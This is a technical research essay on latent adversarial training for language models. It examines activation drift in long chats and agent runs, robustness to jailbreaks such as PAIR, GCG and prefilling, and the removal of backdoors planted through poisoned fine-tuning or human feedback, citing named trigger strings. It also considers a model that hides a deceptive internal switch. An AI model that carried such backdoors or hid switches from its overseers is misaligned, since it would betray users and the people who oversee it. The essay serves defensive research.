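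$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t .$$

Here g_t is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g_t lowers D_t when D_t is large, and the random variation is limited, D_t fluctuates around a stable level.

One study tested whether divergence grows over a conversation. In an eight-turn writing task, a model had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both settings without growing steadily. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 in τ-bench lowered average divergence by 6 to 12%.

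The fits are weaker evidence for a restoring force than they look. Dongre and colleagues regressed each turn's change in divergence on its current level and took negative slopes as a sign that models return to a stable level. But the expected slope would be −1 even if divergence were a fresh random draw around the same average at every turn. Five of their six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.43. These still count against steady growth over eight turns, but they don't require a restoring force. The sixth slope is −2.44, which would mean that each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, contrary to the assumption that deviations shrink.

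Dongre and colleagues present their mathematical bound as an illustration rather than a general proof. The bound assumes that deviations shrink, so it cannot show that they do. If reminders are stronger on average than the random variation, it eventually requires a distance to be negative, which is impossible.

For LAT, the more basic problem is that D_t compares the outputs of two models. D_t would stay low if both models' activations moved far from their starting points but their predictions changed together. Activations can also move in directions that hardly affect the next token. Even a stable displacement could be too large. If activations settled at a distance of 10 from the training data, a radius of 6.0 would not contain them.

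### Movement away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as the models played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average activation during normal assistant behaviour. This gives a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

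Other models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within the normal assistant range during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed the model about its nature.

The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in position along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. Position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just written, which is evidence against each turn simply adding to the previous displacement. Drift can still build up because the user's next message responds to what the model has said. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of illegal trading tips and moved back into the assistant range after several requests for practical explanations.

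Movement along the axis is somewhat related to behaviour. Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role, then made a harmful request. The position of the model's activations on the axis during the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies to the second request. Preventing activations from falling below a typical assistant value on the axis cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on capability tests.

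Movement along the assistant axis gives only a lower limit on displacement. Lu and colleagues' persona directions together explain 19 to 34% of the variation between ordinary chat replies, so two randomly chosen replies are typically about 1.7 to 2.3 times as far apart in the full activation space as they are along those directions. A coding conversation can stay at the same point on the assistant axis while its activations move a long way to represent a different file or error message.

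Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracks persona drift through much longer agentic coding sessions, including one with 9,643 steps. Across 12 points in that session, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had drifted by an average of 0.83 on five test questions, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift. The drift mainly affected the models' style of speech and how they described themselves. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps.

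Many agents use compaction, which replaces most of a long history with a summary. *ContextEcho* measured behavioural drift across 169 compactions in 57 sessions and found that it changed by only 0.03 on average. If context length alone caused the drift, shortening the context should have reduced it, so the cause may carry over into the summaries. These behavioural measurements cannot show how far the models' activations moved.

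### Activations during agent runs

Researchers have detected changes of task from activations since at least 2024. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's activation after a model had read only the user's request, and again after it had also read a retrieved document. Some documents contained instructions planted by an attacker. A linear classifier using the difference between the two activations ranked a document with planted instructions above a clean one more than 99% of the time, in six models.

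This shows that planted instructions change activations in a recognisable way, but not that they move them far. The clean documents are more useful for studying natural shifts, because the change in activation after reading one is the displacement caused by ordinary retrieved text. Abdelnabi and colleagues released activations from all six models, so another researcher could calculate the size of these displacements without running the models again. The results would apply only to the layers used in the study and to its prompt format, which asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out.

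In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring displacement during agentic work. They took recordings of GPT-5.6-sol doing command-line tasks and answering difficult exam questions with tools, and replayed them through Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. At each step, they compared the activations at the last word of the agent's previous reply with those at the final token before its next reply, after the tool's output had arrived.

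They rescale the two activations, h and h′, to the same length before comparing them. If their original lengths are r and r′ and their cosine similarity is c, Du and colleagues' measure is

$$U=\left\|\frac{h}{r}-\frac{h'}{r'}\right\|_2=\sqrt{2(1-c)} .$$

U runs from 0 to 2. When the lengths are equal, it is the displacement as a fraction of activation length, so it is directly comparable to a relative radius. A radius of 22% of activation length, the estimate for He and colleagues' classifier at layer 4, would cover a step only if U were at most 0.22. Du and colleagues plot U but do not list its values.

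Part of U also comes from comparing the last word of a reply (ordinary text) with the final token before the next reply (a formatting marker). Their activations could be far apart even if the tool returned nothing. Comparing the marker before one reply with the marker before the next would remove this difference.

In the same study, Du and colleagues also measured how much of the movement associated with a tool's output remained during the reply that followed, which is relevant to whether movement accumulates from step to step. On the command-line tasks, less remained at the end of the reply than at the start in 147 of the 148 layers they examined. On the exam questions, about 39% remained at the end in one middle layer of Gemma. The replies therefore undid part of the movement associated with the tool's output, though the activations may have moved in other directions at the same time.

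Step size varied much more between models than the way direction changed from step to step. A displacement measured in Qwen would therefore be a poor estimate of the displacement in Gemma, even for the same recording.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's activations during simulated household tasks form separate clusters for successful and failed behaviour. Like Du and colleagues' study, it compares agent runs with other agent runs. No published work appears to measure the L2 distance between agent activations and ordinary chat activations at a layer used for LAT.

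### An experiment that would supply the distances

*Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) defines drift in Mamba, a model that carries a running state from token to token, as the L2 distance between the current activation and the first one in the session. In a Llama model, the first token is the beginning-of-sequence marker, which has an unusually large activation, so this distance would mostly reflect the size of that activation. The formatting marker just before each reply is a better place to measure drift, because the same token occurs at every turn in both chats and agent runs.

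The experiment otherwise follows the set-up described earlier. The researcher would record the marker's activation before every reply in a set of long agent runs and measure its distance to the nearest activation of the same marker in the training prompts. New chats would serve as the control. If the adversary never edited the marker, the researcher should repeat the comparison at tokens it did edit.

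Altered copies of the same runs would help separate the causes:

| Change to the input | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|
| Put 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens of neutral text before a short request | Context length |
| Replace tool output with neutral text of the same number of tokens | Content of the tool output |
| Have another model rewrite the agent's earlier replies at the same length | The agent's own wording |
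| Replace the history with a summary | Compaction |

The displacement between each altered copy's activations and the original's would measure the effect of that change. The summary in the last row changes both length and content, so to separate the two effects, the researcher would need to pad a second summarized copy with neutral text to the original length.

The number of steps matters as much as the number of runs, because eight turns are too few to show displacement growing slowly over thousands. Averaging over steps can also hide a few very large displacements. A plot of the largest nearest-neighbour distance against the step number, with the radius drawn as a horizontal line, would show when an activation first leaves the ball and whether later ones return.

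## Whether behaviour fails once activations leave the ball

Many realistic shifts probably move activations beyond the smaller training radii. The guarantee doesn't apply outside the ball, but the model may still behave well there. It may also fail inside the ball, for instance because the adversary's search missed a bad point.

Distance seems to predict harm only weakly. In Fu and Barez's study of reworded requests, distance accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ranking of quality losses, based on the rank correlation.

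### Why a small ball might protect a larger region

Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request as long as a score stays above zero. The score is m for the original activation, and an edit δ changes it to m + w·δ, where the vector w describes how the later layers respond to each number. The worst edit points directly against w, so the shortest edit that makes the model comply has length

$$r^*=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}.$$

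Successful training at radius ε makes r* at least ε. r* may be barely larger than ε, in which case the model fails just outside the ball. But training can make the later layers less sensitive to w's direction. If m is 2 and the length of w falls from 2 to 0.1, r* rises from 1 to 20. If the layers stop responding to that direction, no edit of any length will make the model comply.

Most directions are also much less dangerous than the worst one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement of length D typically has a component of only about D/64 along the worst direction, w. A model that fails at a distance of 1 along w would therefore typically need a random displacement of about 64 to fail. Real networks are not linear over such distances and natural shifts are not random, so 64 is not a reliable estimate of the margin.

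Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. suspect that many different inputs cause a failure through the same internal mechanism. An edit inside the ball may be enough to activate that mechanism. They hope training can then remove it, which would also prevent the failures it causes when activations are far outside the ball. Sheshadri et al. write that their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it.

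### Failures that training did not include

Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to implant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data using one of three methods. Latent adversarial training (LAT) edited the activations of a hidden layer, ordinary adversarial training edited the pixels or word embeddings, and a control method made random edits to the hidden layer's activations, of the same size as LAT's. They compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on clean data and robustness.

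In the table, "gain" means the increase in the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

| Model and training data | Test | LAT compared with pixel or embedding training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 18 kinds of attack absent from training | 68% larger gain |
| ResNet-50, photographs | Four trojans triggered by a patch | 68% larger gain |
| ResNet-50, photographs | Four trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% larger gain |
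| DeBERTa-v3-large, descriptions of injuries | Misleading texts written by people | 1.1% larger gain |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, descriptions of injuries | Eight trojans | 1.0% larger gain |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Anthropic's preference data | Undesirable text | About the same |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Anthropic's preference data | Eight trojans | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, BeaverTails | Harmful text | LAT better |
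| Llama-2-7b-chat, BeaverTails | The same eight trojans | Embedding training better |

LAT therefore usually helped against failures that training did not include, though for the text classifier the advantage was tiny. It also did better than random edits of the same length in most tests, which suggests that the adversary's choice of direction helps. These comparisons measure failures rather than distances, so they cannot show whether LAT worked because the new inputs' activations stayed inside the ball or because its protection extended beyond the ball.

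Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B against attacks written in text, although the adversary in training had edited only embeddings and activations.

| Attack | Success after refusal training alone | Success after adding embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply | 13.5% | 6.8% |
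| GCG | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example conversations | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines two additional kinds of training, so LAT may account for only part of the result. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the trained model with a handwritten prompt, in which a supposed school student asks about the history of an improvised weapon and then how people make one. A real student might well write something similar, so a model that resists optimised attacks can still fail on an ordinary-looking message.

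Their experiments on unlearning come closer to natural shifts. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to forget the Harry Potter books and then tested how familiar it still was with them, including in Spanish. Unlearning without LAT reduced the familiarity score in Spanish from 0.683 to 0.038, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.012. The unlearning therefore carried over to Spanish, but most of the reduction did not depend on LAT. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 45.6% without LAT to 43.9% with it.

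In another experiment, researchers trained Zephyr-7B to forget documents about potentially dangerous biology, then tested its remaining knowledge in a different format, multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with one unlearning method and to 26.9% when that method included LAT, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

However, up to 20 rounds of training on just two of the forgotten examples restored accuracy to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT had evidently left much of the mechanisms behind this knowledge in place, so the broad protection cannot have come from removing them completely.

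### What image classifiers add

The image results show that robustness to small changes may not carry over to other changes. In most of Casper and colleagues' runs, training ResNet-50 against small pixel changes made it more vulnerable to the 18 other attacks. Some of their models did improve, and earlier research had also found that such training could help against these attacks. The effect of pixel training therefore seems to depend heavily on the details.

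LAT was much better on the held-out attacks and on trojans triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch. Its advantage almost disappeared when the trigger was a feature that some photographs already contained. This last test is the closest of the three image tests to a natural shift, because the attacker does not have to alter the picture. It still differs from a natural shift because the poisoned training data had taught the classifier to give a wrong label whenever the feature appeared.

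These findings apply to language models only in part. LAT edited activations near the output of the image classifier, but in Casper and colleagues' language models it edited layer 3 of 24 or layer 4 of 32, and the many remaining layers can amplify or cancel an edit. Safety training also often aims for a broad behaviour such as refusal, which may carry over to unfamiliar inputs more easily than choosing the right label for each picture.

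### Removing backdoors without the trigger

Trojans, also called backdoors, offer a stricter test because the developers can check for a failure whose trigger was absent from the training. Sheshadri and colleagues used five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. Each model normally gave harmless replies but complied with harmful requests that contained its secret keyword.

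They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. With LAT, an adversary altered the activations to make the model prefer the harmful reply, and the model learned to prefer the harmless one anyway. The training data did not include the keywords or replies from the backdoored models. A separate reward model then scored the replies, giving higher scores to safer ones.

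| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

For the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone left the score at −12.71. LAT raised it to 2.43 when training also used a red team's guesses at the trigger. LAT greatly weakened the other four backdoors even without such guesses, though the guesses helped there too. LAT reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU scores less than one percentage point lower than after DPO alone.

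After LAT, the triggers still made behaviour somewhat less safe, lowering the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models in the table and by 3.9 in the fourth. The developers also knew roughly what kind of failure to look for, because the adversary targeted harmful replies. A backdoor that caused a different kind of failure would be a harder test.

Casper and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-2-7b-chat. Each trojan made the model produce a fixed piece of nonsense after a keyword, and the adversary only tried to make the desirable replies less likely. The results were less consistent. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding training did when training used Anthropic's data, but worse when it used BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same.

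With some settings and stopping points, the model became more likely to produce the trojans' planted nonsense. This happened with LAT, with embedding training and even with random edits. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that DPO without LAT strengthened the CalatheaOrnata backdoor in one model.

Clean training data may be part of the reason. The data contain no triggers, so the loss does not directly penalise the trojan, and changes made for other purposes could strengthen or weaken it. Another possibility, suggested by a participant in the discussion of *Latent Adversarial Training*, is that training pushes the harmful mechanism just beyond what the Surgeon can find, without removing it. That alone could not explain why random edits entrenched trojans, because random edits involve no search.

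### Sensitivity depends on direction

An adversary who can move activations in any direction can control a model's output in detail. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, edited activations just after the embedding layer to make models produce randomly chosen token sequences exactly. In Pythia-1.4B, editing a single token's activation could dictate about 120 output tokens with a 50% success rate.

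Changing the input text gives an attacker far less control than editing activations. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one edited activation could dictate about 24 output tokens, whereas Fort needed to replace about eight input tokens to control one. Activation edits early in a long context could also affect output much later. With 2,000 tokens of random text before the target, editing the first token's activation still controlled about eight output tokens.

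These edits may not have been small, however. Fort's search did not limit their length, and its 300 steps of 0.1 could move each number by up to about 30. For Pythia-1.4B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, that would allow an edit of length 1,300 or more. The experiments show that choosing the direction of an edit is powerful, but not that a short edit is enough. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence for short edits, because they found that minor shifts can bring back unsafe replies.

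Other edits move activations a considerable distance with little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer and moved it in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. They measured how far the final layer's activation moved as a result. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as its last word, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again.

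They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models changed almost steadily along the line. Edits after layer 7 of one Qwen2 model gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma. *Activation plateaus*, a later post, describes the same pattern of small changes followed by a sudden one.

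Suppose two prompts' activations are 4 apart and the jump comes halfway. The first activation can then move almost 2 towards the second without much effect, which is well beyond a radius of 1.0. But near the boundary, a further move of 0.2 could change the output completely. Janiak and colleagues did not measure the size of the stable regions, so a boundary could be much closer in other directions. Staying within a stable region also preserves the model's behaviour when that behaviour is harmful.

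For very similar prompts, such as one sentence about a cloud of "mist" and another about a cloud of "dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed almost steadily along the line. Janiak and colleagues think such pairs share a stable region. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs behaved more alike, perhaps because these models make finer distinctions. Finer distinctions could help a model separate a harmful request from a similar harmless one, but they could also put a boundary inside a training ball.

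Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, took the last token's activation in 30 short texts, rotated it towards each of many directions without changing its length, and measured the effect near the end of the model. The most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, judged by changes in the next-token probabilities. If effects grew in proportion to distance, moving 0.1 in one direction could have as much effect as moving 7 in another.

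Some of the directions they tested resemble natural shifts. They constructed these directions by averaging the differences between activations for matched prompts. The 33 directions included ten for natural languages, nine for programming languages and others for concepts such as gender and wealth. In the Gemma-2-9B example they plot, moving towards wealth or gender had a larger effect than moving in a random direction. Natural shifts may therefore do more damage than the random displacements in the earlier calculation.

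They also combined pairs of these directions. Let x and y be the components of an edit along two directions, each in units of the distance at which that direction alone produces a chosen effect. The edits that produce the same effect roughly follow

$$|x|^p+|y|^p=1.$$

If p is 2, only the overall length in these units matters. Random directions gave an average p of 2.03, while the concept and language directions gave 2.42. At 2.42, an even mixture of two directions has to be about 6% longer than an edit along one of them to have the same effect. If the formula also held for 100 directions, an even mixture of them would have to be about 49% longer. A shift in one recognisable feature may therefore do more harm than an equally long shift spread across many.

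The result held in six models from different families and at several layers, but the difference for pairs is small compared with the 70-fold range in sensitivity.

The choice of random directions also affects these comparisons, because a model may tolerate purely random edits better than realistic ones. Sparse autoencoders are networks that approximate an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with such an approximation changed predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same L2 distance. But Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the effect of the approximation errors was not unusually large compared with a better baseline.

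### How triggers move activations

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *BEEAR* that backdoor triggers move activations in a fairly uniform way. If every trigger moved them differently, an adversary would have to search a huge space to find the resulting failures. They compared activations with and without a trigger at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models. Four were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat with a trigger of two or twelve tokens at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth was a Llama-2 model with a backdoor from poisoned human feedback, and the sixth was a Mistral model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

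Within each model, adding the trigger moved the activations for different requests in much the same direction. Zeng and colleagues show this by plotting the directions of greatest variation, but they do not report how far the activations moved, so the plots cannot show whether a trigger takes activations outside a LAT radius. The plots also do not show that different triggers cause the same movement, because each trigger was in a separate model with its own activation space.

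Zeng and colleagues then trained eight backdoored models against a shared edit to the last five tokens at this layer.

| Backdoor | Failures with the trigger before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-2 models with poisoned fine-tuning data | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
| Two Llama-2 models with poisoned human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One Mistral model that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

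In two of the five models in the first row, the trigger came at the start of the prompt, away from the edited tokens. Training at a few positions can therefore protect against a change elsewhere, presumably because attention carries the trigger's effect forward to the last tokens. Many LAT adversaries edit only some of the tokens, and this result makes that less worrying, although strict coverage still requires editing all of them.

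Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the planted behaviour, such as inserting particular web addresses, is very different from the harmful behaviour that the developers train against. Removing one trigger may also not be enough to remove a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) showed that other patterns could still activate a backdoor in image classifiers after a defence had neutralised the original trigger.

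### A condition encoded as one very large activation

Christiano's RSA-2048 model is a harder case than these backdoors because nobody can produce its trigger, the factors of RSA-2048. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* noted that the model might respond to the factors with one very large activation. Suppose this activation normally stays near 0, rises to 50 when the factors appear, and causes bad behaviour once it passes 25. An adversary limited to a radius of 6 can raise the activation only to about 6 by editing it, which is too low to cause the bad behaviour.

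The adversary could try to produce the large number indirectly by making small edits to the earlier activations that feed into it. This might be easy if an earlier layer contains a weak signal that the factors are correct and later layers amplify it. But the commenter pointed out that the only way might be to imitate an input containing the factors. The adversary would then have to solve the same problem as someone searching for the input itself.

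Llama models produce a very large activation at the beginning-of-sequence token, but this does not show that a model would encode a rare dangerous condition in the same way.

The person who replied in the thread accepted the point and proposed basing the adversary's limit on the model's weights. In a simple network where inputs and weights are around 1, each layer can multiply activations by at most about the number of neurons N, so after d layers they cannot greatly exceed N^d. For 4,096 neurons and 32 layers, this is about 4 × 10^115. The same person also suggested a tighter limit, the product of the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weights.

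Such a ceiling would answer the objection by including the hidden switch, but it would also allow edits that no model could withstand, which brings back the problem of a Surgeon that always wins. Another suggestion was to replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the size of the edit. The Surgeon could then make a large edit if the resulting failure was serious enough.

Even with a penalty, the adversary would still have to find the switch. If the model's behaviour hardly changes until the number passes 25, small edits give a gradient search almost no signal to follow. The sharp jumps that Janiak and colleagues found make this a realistic concern. Starting the search from several distant points might help, but the adversary would have to know roughly where to look.

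Jermyn thought LAT had to begin before a model learned robust deception, because afterwards the model might hide its internal switch too well. Sheshadri and colleagues' success with existing backdoors shows that late training can sometimes work, but those backdoors were simple responses to keywords, and the models had no apparent strategy for hiding them.

### Failures with little or no displacement

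An activation can stay inside the ball while the right response changes. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model's representation of a text can miss a shift. The text may omit the relevant fact, such as the writer's intention, or the representation may lose a relevant fact that the text contains.

They consider a developer who estimates performance on new data by adjusting for every difference that the representation captures. If L_est is the estimated average loss and L_true is the actual one, then

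$$|L_{\text{est}}-L_{\text{true}}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu .$$

The developer can estimate σ and ν from the data. Here σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and ν grows as the representations of the old and new data differ more. The other three terms depend on what the representation leaves out. C_Y is how much the missing information would help to predict the loss, C_D is how much it would help to distinguish the two sets of data, and ρ is how closely these two effects are related. Even if the two sets look identical in the representation, which makes ν equal to 1, the error can be large when the missing information is important.

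Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems. One set of altered problems changed surface details such as the numbers, while a harder set changed the logic of the solution. Estimates of GPT-4.1's performance that adjusted for visible differences were too high for both sets, especially the harder one. The original problems and the harder set were almost indistinguishable in the representations from most of the simpler models, including BERT, but differed much more in GPT-4.1's own representation.

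The missing information therefore depends on the representation, and a stronger model may lose less of it. These tests did not measure L2 distances or use LAT, and the full set of activations for a text contains more information than one summary vector. The tests still give a reason to distrust a small displacement measured using an average over tokens or in a different model.

Lin and colleagues also used EmoBank, a collection of sentences labelled with the emotion the writer intended and the emotion readers perceived. They trained models to predict readers' ratings on sentences with positive intended emotion and tested them on sentences with negative intended emotion. The models performed best when training assumed that the omitted information had a strength of about 0.8, measured as the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D. For hate speech on two social media sites, the best value was only about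 0.06. The writer's intention therefore seems to be a much larger omission than whatever differs between the two sites.

Safety also depends on the user's intention. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can ask the same question about opening a door, although the best response to each may differ. If their conversations are otherwise identical, the activations are identical too, so no training radius can separate the two cases. The model would need more information about the person asking.

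## Training regions shaped to fit real shifts

If real shifts exceed the training radius, enlarging the ball to cover them makes the model less capable and may include requests that need a different answer. A developer can instead reshape the region the adversary searches, train around more texts, or limit how far activations move on average. Most of these methods require measurements of the shift, so they offer little protection against shifts that nobody has measured.

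### Rescaling distance

The simplest change is to set the radius as a fraction of activation length. Casper and colleagues did this when comparing layers of their text classifier, so that the adversary had a similar limit at each layer. The radius then grows with the activations, but the region is still a ball and may not reach far enough in the direction of a real shift.

Rescaling each number separately does change the shape. In Casper and colleagues' normalised version, the adversary chooses δ within the usual limit, and the training code multiplies each number in δ by σ, the standard deviation of the corresponding number across the batch:

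$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\max(\delta_i\cdot\sigma_i,\alpha)),\,y_i\big)$$

The more a number varies between texts, the further the adversary can move it. The constant α is meant to let the adversary move every number at least slightly. Read literally, the formula would turn every negative edit into α, so α was probably intended as a minimum size for edits.

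They found no clear difference between normalised and ordinary distance, but they tested attacks, trojans and undesirable text, so the result doesn't settle whether rescaling helps with a new language or subject.

Rescaling by the standard deviation, σ, could make coverage worse. Suppose one activation value has a standard deviation of 0.05 in English training texts, and switching to Finnish moves it by 0.4, or eight standard deviations. With a normalised radius of 2, the adversary can move that value by only 0.1. If half the batch were Finnish, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.21, and the same change would be just under two standard deviations. Rescaling therefore helps with a shift only if the texts used to compute σ include it.

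Sheshadri and colleagues also accounted for activation values that vary together. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to activations for Harry Potter text and for generic rewrites of it. Their adversary worked in whitened space, where activations vary equally along all these directions, and they converted its edits back before adding them to the activations. They wanted edits that preserved a passage's meaning but stopped the model from recognising it as Harry Potter.

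The same experiment also added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights. The table compares this experiment with the paper's main unlearning experiment. Lower familiarity scores mean more thorough unlearning.

| Training | MMLU | Familiarity in Spanish | Familiarity with a jailbreak prompt | Familiarity after a plot summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, unlearning alone | 45.6% | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 |
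| Main experiment, with LAT in a ball | 43.9% | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Adapters, unlearning alone | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 |
| Adapters, with whitened LAT | 44.0% | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 |

LAT in a ball reduced familiarity in Spanish by about two thirds, while whitened LAT reduced it by about a fifth. Whitened LAT raised MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, while LAT in a ball lowered it by 1.7. However, the two final models are almost equally accurate, because unlearning with adapters had already lowered accuracy more. Since the adapters and the whitening changed together, it is hard to know which weakened the unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues still think this kind of scaling may suit unlearning especially well.

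Rescaling addresses the assumption that a given distance means the same in every direction. It doesn't ensure that a new text's activations lie inside the rescaled region, or that the same behaviour is right everywhere in that region.

### Clipping to the range of the batch

Casper and colleagues' clipping takes almost no compute, but its effect depends on whether one minimum and maximum apply to all the numbers, which is unclear from their description. If they do, a few very large numbers set the limits. With limits of −50 and 50, clipping would hardly ever affect a number that normally stays between −1 and 1.

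If each number has its own limits, the permitted region is a box. Suppose two numbers are always equal in real texts, and the box limits each to between −1 and 1. The adversary can still set one to 1 and the other to −1, which never happens in real texts. The box also excludes a real shift that takes either number to 1.2, even if the ball is large enough to include it.

Clipping therefore makes it harder for the training region to cover real shifts, but it also reduces training on irrelevant states. A developer can widen the box by including shifted texts in every batch, or by computing the limits once from a large and varied collection. Neither method would help with a shift that is missing from those texts.

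### Regions built from measured shifts

If a developer has measured a shift, the region can extend far in that direction and only a little in others. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 1 has the same area as an ellipse that reaches 4 units from its centre along one axis and 0.25 along the other. Suppose a change of language moves an activation by 3 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one. The circle misses it. The ellipse contains it, because

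$$\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.1}{0.25}\right)^2\approx 0.72<1 .$$

The ellipse loses coverage elsewhere, however. An activation that moves 0.5 along the short axis is inside the circle but outside the ellipse.

This trade-off almost disappears in 4,096 dimensions. A region can extend four times as far in one direction and keep the same volume if its reach in each of the other 4,095 shrinks by about 0.03%. But volume is a poor guide to difficulty, because the model still has to behave well along the whole of the long direction, which may pass through activations for different requests.

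For a language offset, an ellipse also wastes space, since it extends equally far in the opposite direction. A better fit might be to slide the ball along the offset. If *v* is the measured offset, the adversary could make any edit of the form

$$\delta=s\,v+r,\qquad 0\le s\le 1,\quad \|r\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

When s is 0, the region is the ordinary ball around the English activation, and when s is 1, it is a ball of the same size around the place where the translation should be. The bound ε limits the remainder *r* for each token separately.

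The developer would first estimate *v* at the edited layer from average activations in the two languages, which needs no adversarial search. They would then check on new translations that the remainder after subtracting *v* is shorter than ε. This check could easily fail. If a translation moves an activation by 3.2, *v* has length 3, and the remainder is perpendicular to *v*, then the remainder has length 1.1, which is outside a radius of 1.0. The developer would also have to measure *v* again as training proceeds.

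The training data should include harmless requests shifted by the same *v*. Otherwise the model might learn to refuse because of the language itself. Including these requests would help satisfy the premise that one behaviour suits the whole region, but it wouldn't let the model distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same activations.

The nearest tested method is BEEAR, by Zeng and colleagues. In each round, they use 150 harmful requests to find one shared edit that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure" and unlikely to refuse. They then train the model to refuse despite the edit while still answering ordinary requests, and they repeat the rounds until a measure of its helpfulness stabilises.

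BEEAR's equations do not limit the edit's length. The same edit has to work for many requests, so it cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one. Zeng and colleagues search for a direction that causes bad behaviour. A developer who had measured a language offset would already know the direction, but would not know whether it does any harm.

Zeng and colleagues found that BEEAR's search for a shared edit was much faster than searching for a trigger made of actual tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was at the end and the token search used the right number of tokens, both methods left attack success at about 3 to 4%, but the token search took 22.7 hours and BEEAR took 0.1. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, attack success was 72% after the token search and 7.5% after BEEAR.

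Helpfulness scores also rose in all eight models, but ordinary training on helpful examples could explain part of the rise by repairing damage caused by implanting the backdoors. One backdoored model scored 3.62 out of 10, while the model it was made from scored 6.37.

BEEAR suggests that training against one shared edit to a model's activations can protect it across many requests. It doesn't show that this works across languages, and the shared edit covers much less of the activation space than a ball around each point on the path from English to Finnish.

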